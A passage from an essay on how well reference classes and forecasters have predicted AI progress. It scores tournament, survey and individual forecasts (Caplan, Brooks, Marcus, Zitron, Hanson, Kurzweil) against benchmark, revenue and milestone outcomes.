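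Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have forecasters predict milestones, such as benchmark results and economic effects, and have governments choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they expect restrictions to increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. That is a fair point, and Narayanan and Kapoor need separate evidence for their claim about restrictions.

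### Reasoning from causes

Yudkowsky proposes instead to set the labels aside, ask what is known about the process, and draw only weak, qualitative conclusions. For self-improving AI, a forecaster would ask whether a system can do an AI researcher's work, whether its discoveries make the next system better at that work, and whether each round produces enough progress to drive another. Cotra reasons this way in calculating how much extra research labour would double the pace of progress.

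Knowledge of causes can separate cases that a simple reference class would treat alike. In 1900 nobody had built an aeroplane or a perpetual motion machine, but birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and physics ruled out perpetual motion.

The method has often failed too. Dreyfus's analysis of human thought, for example, predicted the limits of hand-written rules better than those of digital computers. Detailed thinking can also make a forecast worse. In another study that Yudkowsky describes, people who planned exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who made no such plan expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before.

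Cautious conclusions avoid some of these errors but are hard to check. Yudkowsky's example, that some AI will "eventually" improve itself explosively, has no date, so nobody can give it a Brier score. In 2009 taw asked for evidence that such forecasts beat chance. Hanson suggested collecting past controversies, recording which style of argument each side used, and checking which style was right more often.

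### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence that past cases improve forecasts comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019) describes it. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly about world politics, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The questions generally looked between a month and a year ahead, and the organisers chose ones where a reasonable probability was between 10% and 90%. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. Its combined forecasts beat the control group's by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

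The project also ran an experiment in which some volunteers, chosen at random, took a training module of less than an hour on base rates, comparison classes, statistical models, common biases and how to average several opinions. Their Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the other volunteers', and the benefit appeared in all four years. Because the volunteers were chosen at random, the difference can't be due to keener people opting for training.

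However, the experiment tested the training as a whole. To see which parts mattered, the researchers asked trained forecasters to label their explanations with the principles they had used. Only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better forecasts. Kokotajlo points out that questions with a good comparison class may be easier to forecast. The evidence for reference classes on their own is therefore weaker than the evidence for the training.

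Tetlock had run a smaller tournament for experts from 1987 to 2003. Many of them did worse than chance, and simple rules that extended each case's recent trend beat all the experts. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worst. Tetlock still values the detailed causal models they build, because other forecasters can draw on them. Like Kahneman, he advises starting from similar cases and then adjusting.

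Questions about AI over decades are very different from those in the tournament. In Tetlock's earlier study, the experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, and he knows of no evidence that anyone can forecast politics or economics ten years ahead beyond the obvious. The organisers' 10% floor also excluded rare events. A superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed guessed that continued falls in the price of computer hardware are fairly easy to predict and new technologies very hard. But people who were accurate on one type of question tended to be accurate on others, which suggests a general skill. The results are a good reason to use past cases to forecast next year's benchmark scores, but a much weaker reason to use them to forecast human-level AI in the 2040s.

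Some records do support long forecasts. One of taw's readers noted that people have repeatedly expected shortages of coal, food or oil to end economic growth, and that the record of other 20-year periods since 1800 would have correctly suggested continued growth of 2% to 3%. Yudkowsky answered with nuclear weapons, powered flight and the internet, which had no earlier cases to count. These examples are compatible because economic growth combines the effects of many separate causes, while an invention may depend on a few.

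### Testing a class before its answer is known

These arguments suggest four tests that a forecaster can apply without knowing how the new case will turn out.

One test of a reference class is whether someone fixed the rule for membership before looking at the outcomes, preferably by using a list that already existed for another purpose. Flyvbjerg's completed road projects come close to meeting this test. The earlier AI booms don't meet it, because people who agree about the history still count anywhere from 1 to 25 booms.

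Next, the new case should differ from the past cases no more than they differ from one another. Yudkowsky uses this test to distinguish forecasts about homework from forecasts about AI. The new case should also resemble the past cases more than it resembles cases that turned out the opposite way, at least in the features that plausibly drive the outcome.

A reference class also needs enough cases. If each AI boom had a 78% chance of success, two failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty, so two failed booms rule out only success rates above about 78%. By the same standard, twenty-five independent failures would rule out success rates above about 11%.

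Finally, the record of outcomes should not depend on hindsight. A reader commenting on taw's 2010 post recalled that everyone he knew in the intelligence world in the late 1980s had expected the Soviet Union to last ten years at most. Hanson asked whether anyone had documented this. The reader consulted a historian, who knew of plenty of informal talk but only two firm predictions, one made more or less after the event.

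| Class and new case | Members fixed in advance | New case no odder than the rest | Enough cases | Free of hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed roads, for a new road | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| METR's chart, for models a year ahead | Mostly | Yes, for now | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity and similar technologies, for the spread of AI | No | Disputed | No | Partly |
| Earlier AI booms, for the present one | No | Disputed | No | Partly |
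| Beliefs in a coming new world, for advanced AI | No | No | Yes | No |

METR's chart passes the second test only while people and AI systems divide the research roughly as they did for earlier models. If AI takes over most of that work, a different process will produce the next models, and the earlier points on the chart will be less useful for predicting them.

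## How groups of forecasters did on questions about AI

We can use the four tests above to judge a reference class before anyone knows the answer. Since 2016 several groups have also made dated forecasts about AI, and we can now score many of them because their dates have passed.

### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough exercise is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related threats. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons, and competed for rewards for accuracy and for persuading others. They made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

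By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers these 38, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the findings. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

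| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, but still far off. On the olympiad question, their forecast of 8.6% has a Brier score of 0.84, compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters' 2.3%. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The errors on the four questions aren't independent, because better language models lay behind all four results, and a forecaster who misjudged that one development would have missed on every question. The experts' figures may also come from very few people. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts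 tell us about AI timelines?* reports that only five to nine AI specialists answered each of the questions about when advanced AI would arrive.

The superforecasters who underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in clean energy, so a general distrust of new technology does not explain their low AI forecasts. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, but the actual price was $7.50. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Clean energy experts were further off, forecasting $3.50 and 0.60 million tonnes. Specialists expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for energy. A fixed rule of trusting or discounting specialists' optimism would therefore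 have failed in one of the two fields.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everybody's forecasts improved on the typical individual by about one standard deviation and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

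The no-change rule did well in the tournament partly because many of the questions were about rare events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. It would have failed on the AI questions, because no AI system had reached the gold standard in 2022 and the benchmark scores rose a long way.

### Did past hype lower the forecasts?

Participants used the argument from past AI booms on some questions. In the written reasons that Hadshar quotes, at least five teams mentioned the poor record of earlier AI predictions. One wrote that experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism". Another cited the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. A third said its members differed mainly over whether to project from the past year or two or to take "the long view", in which people had been making over-optimistic predictions about AI for some 75 years.

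All these quotations are about when advanced AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. Hadshar does not cover the teams' reasons for their benchmark and olympiad forecasts. Past hype may have lowered those forecasts too, since the same people made them in the same few months, but this is a guess.

Other teams cited an opposite record, in which AI had reached particular milestones sooner than experts expected. The two records are compatible, because people can predict human-level AI too early and still underestimate next year's test scores. Failed forecasts of human-level AI are the wrong reference class for a question about an exam, because they are little evidence of how fast scores on it will rise.

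The second record does not justify raising every AI forecast, either. Open Philanthropy analysed a Metaculus tournament on AI progress by checking where each result fell within the range forecasters had predicted. The results were spread evenly across the range, which gives no sign of bias in either direction. If forecasters had regularly underestimated progress, the results would have bunched near the top. One XPT team had argued that Metaculus users lean towards optimism about technology.

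### Benchmark scores since 2024

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, invited its readers to forecast the coming year, and 421 people took part. They were very different from the superforecasters. According to Epoch AI, most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

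| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = a human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real faults in Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
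| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Three of the starting scores include OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared while the survey was open. It raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so people who answered after that had a much easier question. They made up 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* by the AI Futures Project, which helped design the survey.

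Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low by 13 and 20 points, and one was too high by 7. All five were closer than a forecast of no change would have been. The RE-Bench forecast may have been so close partly by luck, because the final score comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have done better.

Forecasters missed by the most on Cybench, probably for two reasons. Several people who explained their forecasts had not extended the existing trend, and many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected companies to train hard for a test whose scores they like to advertise, and their forecasts were too high.

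A more cautious group has done worse at forecasting benchmark scores. Since mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a fixed panel of computer scientists, economists, people in the industry, superforecasters and members of the public to record what each group believes about AI and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the fourth survey, in late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

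This apparent five years of progress in a few weeks was measured on only 15 hard problems, as a reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the experts' forecast of 14% corresponds to two, so the forecast was too low by three problems. Earlier models had already solved three between them, although none had solved more than one.

The eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, provides a clearer case. It included a question about METR's chart, on which the longest task that any AI system could then complete with 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

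These forecasts were cautious. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours over the 255 days to 31 December is 1.18 doublings, or one every 216 days. That is slower than the 196-day doubling time METR fitted to data since 2019. The 131-day doubling time it fitted to data since 2023 would have given 5.8 hours. METR calculated these rates for 50% success, so the comparison assumes that the horizon the panel forecast grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon. On that assumption, the panel was forecasting a slowdown, and there was no sign of one by May.

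### Milestones dated by AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. She asked them when AI would reach milestones such as beating the best players of the video game StarCraft or writing a bestselling novel.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the list almost seven years later. The researchers' median answers implied that about nine milestones should have happened, and Levermore judged that ten had. Their Brier score was 0.21, where lower is better. It would have been 0.26 if they had predicted that every milestone would take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had divided every predicted time by 1.5. The researchers had the general pace right and showed no tendency to hype. But answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, only slightly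 worse, so they were not good at telling which milestones would come first.

The score depends on some debatable judgments. A correction in the version published by Rethink Priorities changed the judgments on two milestones, including StarCraft, and moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. Forecasts for individual milestones erred in both directions. Researchers had given even odds that AI would master a set of Atari games by 2026, and *Atari early* judged that this had happened early. The same post noted that they had also given even odds that AI would play Angry Birds at a human level within four years, which had not happened.

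Researchers also revised their dates for some milestones long before those dates arrived. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed a similar population for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a bestselling novel had moved from 2059 to 2034, possibly because of new methods for processing language.

In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Little more than a year later, Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

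### Revenue, dangerous abilities and public concern

Half of the AI Digest survey covered topics other than benchmarks, and the forecasts on those had larger errors. For the end of 2025, the median forecast of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's combined annualised revenue (the current rate of sales scaled up to a full year) was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the old figure explains less than half of the miss. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year, while many of the participants who explained their reasoning had assumed two or three times. The participants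 expected AI to transform the world within about fifteen years, but they underestimated how much customers would pay for it the next year.

They made the opposite error about the public, overestimating the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was that the share would rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it rose only to about 0.6%. Some of those who gave much higher figures had expected job losses and safety fears to cause a surge. The question doesn't capture all concern about AI, since a person can worry about AI and still think prices or health care are more important.

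Another group of questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave 60% for hacking, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts have a combined Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. On weapons, many participants reasoned correctly that models would struggle to invent a new kind of threat, but they overlooked that a model could also reach the higher rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

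The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has a longer record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for those that were partly right. The most recent batch did worst on full hits, with two out of ten.

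A hit rate of 48% is hard to interpret, because the predictions carry no probabilities and nobody knows how many would have come true by chance. The authors also choose and grade the predictions. Comparing topics is more informative. Among predictions made up to 2024, those about companies, products and adoption scored 75% with half credit, those about research scored 63%, and those about investment and about geopolitics each scored 38%. With only four to sixteen predictions per topic, these differences could easily be chance.

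Many of the failed predictions came true after their deadlines. The 2018 State of AI Report predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but this took until about 2022. The 2023 report predicted that someone would spend over a billion dollars training a single model, which also happened late. One of the worst misses was a sceptical prediction that investment in humanoid robots would fade because the robots had no clear market.

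These records differ by type of question, mainly in the direction of the error. Forecasts were mostly too low or about right on benchmark scores, much too low on revenue, and too high on public concern. Epoch AI suggests that people did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. That explanation fits public concern better than revenue, where forecasters had a trend to extrapolate but it sped up. AI products sold almost twice as much in 2025 as enthusiasts expected, whereas they would have sold less than expected if AI had been overhyped in the ordinary sense. However, revenue measures what customers pay, not how much they gain.

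### Dates for human-level AI

So far, accuracy on short-term forecasts has not shown whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, participants who expected machines to surpass human workers after 2030 scored only very slightly better than those who expected it by 2030.

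The AI Futures Project notes that the participants' median date for human-level AI was 2030 and that they were about right on benchmarks, which "would naively indicate" that AI is on track for 2030. The two camps' forecasts were equally accurate, which weakens that inference. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean for human-level AI, so a good benchmark forecast supports both camps equally.

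Surveys of AI researchers show how their forecast dates have changed. Most asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but the 2019 survey asked about almost all economically relevant tasks.

| Year of survey | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

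*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the jump to 2047 reflects real evidence or an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. The earlier rows count against a simple habit, because from 2016 to 2022 the researchers gave dates about 40 years away and barely changed them, so the wait shortened as time passed. Those two years are comparable because, as Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* stresses, Grace's 2022 survey put the same questions to the same kind of researcher as the first. The date then moved twelve years earlier in a survey taken a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers may have been reacting to good evidence, to excitement, or to both.

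Answers also depend heavily on wording. Zhang and colleagues found that people expected a 57% shorter wait for human-level AI when asked for the year by which it would reach a given probability than when asked for its probability by a given year. Superforecasters' median forecasts after the 2022 tournament were inconsistent too. They gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a 3% chance by 2100, even though the longer period includes the shorter one.

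The expert panel should eventually give better evidence, because its members answer the same question more than once. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. Superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39 points but remained slightly lower. The median expert now gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The panel defines this as a commercial system that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If this agreement happens, the median expert's date for it is 2050 and the median superforecaster's is 2047. The expert's figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

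The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about superintelligent machines, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI specialists 9%.

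## How named sceptics and enthusiasts did

Several prominent sceptics and enthusiasts have published dated forecasts under their own names. Most explained the basis for their forecasts, so we can check their reasoning as well as their results, whereas a group's median doesn't show which comparison each forecaster had in mind. These individual records are harder to assess than a tournament's, because few of the forecasters stated probabilities, they chose their own questions, and many graded themselves.

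### An exam bet against a 95% base rate

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, bet against AI on the basis of past hype. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, he estimated in *AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023) that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and he doubted that AI would be an exception. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, bet him $500 that by 30 January 2029 an AI would earn an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. Caplan would do the grading, and Barnett could appeal to another economist.

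Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4, and a reader of Caplan's blog gave it the same exam. Caplan (2023), in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, gave its answers 73 out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A. He had expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. Barnett (2023), in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, had marked GPT-4's answers separately and also given them an A, though not by a wide margin. To rule out luck or leaked answers, Caplan then tried an exam from a course he had never taught before, and GPT-4 got the highest mark in the class (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

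After the first of these results, Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He did not concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, and a prediction market later put his chance at 7%. The deadline is still two years away, but the forecast behind the bet failed within three months. His base rate was how often new technologies disappoint their buyers, which was the wrong reference class for predicting an exam score.

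Barnett had made a similar mistake himself. He and a colleague, Tamay Besiroglu, had lost an earlier bet that AI progress would be slow. On the market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he explained that he had not thought carefully about the milestones and that extending past trends would have shown he should expect to lose.

Until the exam bet, Caplan had won all 20 of his bets that had come due, by his own count on the blog Econlib. After 14 wins, he had argued that such a run almost certainly shows superior judgment. How much it shows depends on the bets. Someone guessing on even-chance questions would win 20 in a row about once in a million attempts. But someone who always bets that nothing dramatic will happen, and is right 95% of the time, has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of winning 20 in a row. Other people took the opposite side each time, so Caplan probably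 did judge those questions better than they did. The run is much weaker evidence that he could tell when something dramatic would happen.

### Scoring someone who always says no

A reader of Caplan's blog objected that anyone who applied his base rate would always predict "no", be right more than 95% of the time, and miss every transformative technology until it was obvious. The Brier score shows how little those correct answers are worth. Suppose that companies announce 100 breakthroughs and five turn out to be real. A forecaster who gives 60% to the real five and 5% to the other 95 scores

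(5 × 0.4² + 95 × 0.05²) / 100 = 0.0104.

| Probabilities given to the 100 announcements | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% to every one | 0.05 |
| 5% to every one | 0.0475 |
| 60% to the five real ones, 5% to the rest | 0.010 |
| 60% to the five real ones and ten others, 5% to the rest | 0.046 |
| 60% to the five real ones and twenty others, 5% to the rest | 0.082 |
| 60% to every one | 0.35 |

A sceptic who always says 0% is right 95 times out of 100 but scores almost five times worse than the forecaster who can spot the five real breakthroughs. An enthusiast who picks all five can also raise ten false alarms and still score slightly better than someone who always forecasts the base rate, but with twenty false alarms the enthusiast scores much worse. To compare a sceptic with an enthusiast, we need to know every claim that each of them judged, including the forgotten ones.

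Very safe predictions distort a record in the same way. A correct forecast made at 99.99% adds almost nothing to the total error, while a wrong one adds nearly 1. Someone with 90 such successes and ten such failures has an average error of about 0.10. Making 900 more predictions that could hardly fail would lower the average to about 0.01 without any gain in insight.

### Brooks and "no earlier than"

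On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He based them on 42 years of watching how fast research, hype and large-scale deployment each move. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that the predictions had held up pretty well and that overall he had been a little too optimistic.

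*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) has 53 dates in its tables. Of these, 42 are years before which Brooks predicts something will not happen, including six labelled "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. Only ten are dates by which he predicts something will have happened. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is correct whether the event comes in 2029, in 2060 or never. Someone who had written "no earlier than 2100" in every row would have been right about everything that has not happened yet.

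Brooks's predictions were informative in 2018 because many people were promising the opposite. Some readers took offence when he said that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He also gave 2028 as the earliest date for robots that help elderly people in and out of bed or carry parcels to the door, and he reports that nobody has yet given a convincing demonstration of either. Such wide margins show that other people were badly wrong, but they don't show that Brooks had the timing right. He now calls his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, although they are years later than SpaceX's.

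His "by" dates are a harder test, and the results are mixed. He expected suborbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026, but both companies in that business have paused. He expected two American companies to have launched people into orbit by 2022, but the second, Boeing, did so only in 2024. His most successful prediction was that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published the key paper. Language models won that recognition in 2023, and the paper that introduced their design, the transformer, had appeared in June 2017. Brooks says he got the timing right, which he partly credits to luck, but had no idea what the new thing would be. An outside grader might object that language models are a form of deep learning, not something beyond it.

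The most disputed verdict concerns Brooks's prediction that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo's service in San Francisco looks very much like one. Brooks uses the label "hemming and hawing" for cases in which the promised thing seems to have arrived but people still do part of the work. Besides its remote helpers, Waymo has staff who answer passengers and gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in December 2025, cars that reached dark traffic lights sent requests for human confirmation. The requests piled up, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions. Brooks is right that the cars are not fully independent, but a reader who took "driverless taxi service" in its everyday sense would mark this prediction wrong by several years.

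Brooks also names a case where deployment went faster than he expected. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, so its total flights grew about 38% a year. He had made no prediction about it, so it does not count against his score. A list of "no earlier than" dates like his can hardly ever record that something went faster than its author expected.

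### Marcus under three graders

Marcus usually argues from technical weaknesses, not from earlier booms. He has written since 1998 about neural networks failing on cases unlike their training data, and he expects language models to keep making things up for that reason. At the end of 2025 he counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for the year as correct. He had predicted, among other things, that the year would bring no artificial general intelligence (AGI), no cure for hallucinations (confident false statements) and no reliable agents. If "high confidence" meant about 95%, 16 out of 17 is about what a well-calibrated forecaster would get.

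An outside reviewer has graded one of these predictions. Marcus predicted that no AI system would solve more than four of the hard tasks on a list he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor (2025) graded the prediction as correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of other people's forecasts.

His score for 2024 shows how much a grader can change. Marcus claimed seven out of seven. At his request Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, graded the same list and reached 3.25. Habryka agreed fully on two items, that there would be price wars and that nobody would find a robust solution to hallucinations. The disagreements came from wording:

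- Marcus had predicted "no massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". OpenAI did not release GPT-5 in 2024, but it did introduce reasoning models, which Habryka considered the biggest advance in years.
- Marcus had predicted modest lasting adoption by companies. Habryka saw nearly every company trying to adopt AI, while Marcus replied that trying is not adopting.
- Marcus had predicted seven to ten models at GPT-4's level. Habryka counted more than 20 and gave 0.35 of a point for a forecast that pointed at something real.

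Marcus called the grading biased and said he deserved credit for his GPT-5 prediction, since almost everybody had thought the model was imminent. He has a point, as a prediction market gave a 76% chance at the start of 2024 that GPT-5 would arrive within the year, and the market's score on that question was 0.58. But the bracketed test and the general claim before it had different outcomes, and each man graded the prediction on the part he thought mattered.

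The largest check, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026), used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Marcus's posts and grade them against the evidence up to 2 March 2026. Among the claims that could be checked, he was right more often than wrong, and he did best on specific technical criticisms. This supports Marcus as a critic of particular systems, but it is weaker evidence of his skill as a forecaster, because many claims in such a collection describe existing faults. A point he repeats in fifty posts may count fifty times, and the claims don't come with probabilities. Claude and ChatGPT may also share mistakes as graders.

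Some of his forecasts for 2026 are much easier to refute than others. "No AGI in 2026" and "home robots will be all demo and very little product" could be proved wrong. He also wrote that people would look back on 2025 as the year of the peak bubble, but added that valuations might rise before they fell. Valuations did rise in 2026, and since he had allowed for that, the rise doesn't make the forecast right or wrong.

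### Zitron and the winters that did not come

Ed Zitron, a writer who also runs a public relations firm, is among the most widely cited critics of the AI industry. The programmer Dan Luu, who had earlier reviewed well-known futurists and found them mostly wrong, reviewed Zitron's predictions in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* and found that they did poorly too. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta a dying company and said the technology giants were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. He called Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million. He also predicted that hallucinations would not improve, which would have capped AI at its 2024 level.

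Luu chose the predictions informally, asking ChatGPT for a list, reading the posts it pointed to and dropping anything untestable. Luu is openly contemptuous of Zitron and expects the review to contain errors. However, the review leaves out one supposed miss that other critics cite, the claim that OpenAI would collapse within two years. Zitron's original post predicted that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu gives no credit for this either, because a company that loses money must nearly always do one or the other.

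Zitron's failures are weak evidence against the argument from past AI booms, because he did not rely on it. He has mocked people who say, without checking, that AI is "just like the dot com boom". He argued instead from company figures, some of them wrong, and with extreme confidence. His record is a reason to be wary of such certainty and of the claim that progress had already stopped.

Others predicted another AI winter. In May 2018 the researcher Filip Piekniewski argued in a widely read blog post that one was well on its way, and in January 2020 the BBC asked whether one was close. Brooks predicted in his 2018 list that by 2020 popular articles would declare the era of deep learning over, and such articles did appear. In early 2024 he was still suggesting that a winter might be imminent, but none had arrived by December 2026.

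People who expected a crash also bet on it. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet between Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) at odds implying a one-in-six chance of a crash by the end of 2026. A crash requires at least two of three signs: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter in which Nvidia's data centre sales fall below $8.5 billion. OpenAI's sales were running at about $20 billion a year by late 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Code alone had passed a rate of $500 million a year by that September, so the side that bet on a crash has effectively lost.

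Even so, eight years without a winter doesn't show that winters are over. AI has had two in the 70 years since 1956, or about 3% a year, and at that rate any eight years would have a 78% chance of passing without one. The record does count against people who said a winter was near, since they needed good reasons to put the chance far above 3% a year, and their reasons haven't held up.

### A century, or a few years

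Hanson's 2019 forecast that human-level AI was at least a century away looks too far ahead to score directly, but parts of his interview with AI Impacts can be checked. He asked how *lumpy* progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps. If AI arrived in a single jump after an average wait of 200 years, the chance would be one in 200 each year. Hanson thought progress comes mostly in many small steps, which makes an early surprise even less likely.

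As Hanson expected, human-level AI has not arrived in the seven years since then, but this favours his view by only two to one. A forecaster who gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving each year would still have had a 48% chance of seeing none by now, against about 97% for someone who gave it half a percent.

Other evidence from the same interview points the other way. Hanson said that people with long and broad experience of AI are the best guide to how far away the goal is, and that he would be very surprised to hear any of them say it was close. In 2025 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind with more than two decades in the field, gave a 50% chance of AGI within three years, according to Taylor's list. Surveys of AI researchers have also moved toward earlier dates, and sales of AI products have far exceeded the figure in Hanson's bet. Neither expert opinion nor sales show that human-level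 AI is near, but Hanson had proposed watching both.

### Enthusiasts whose dates passed

The best-known enthusiast with a long record is Ray Kurzweil, who forecasts by extending exponential trends, above all in computing power. He graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Luu checked the same predictions and counted 7%. Two fair graders would not normally differ this much, even if one were stricter, so the 86% deserves little trust, and Luu's figure would also need a second grader. Some misses are beyond dispute, such as Kurzweil's 2001 prediction of unlimited lifespans by 2011. Extending a trend in computing power was reasonable, but he also had to assume that medicine would keep pace.

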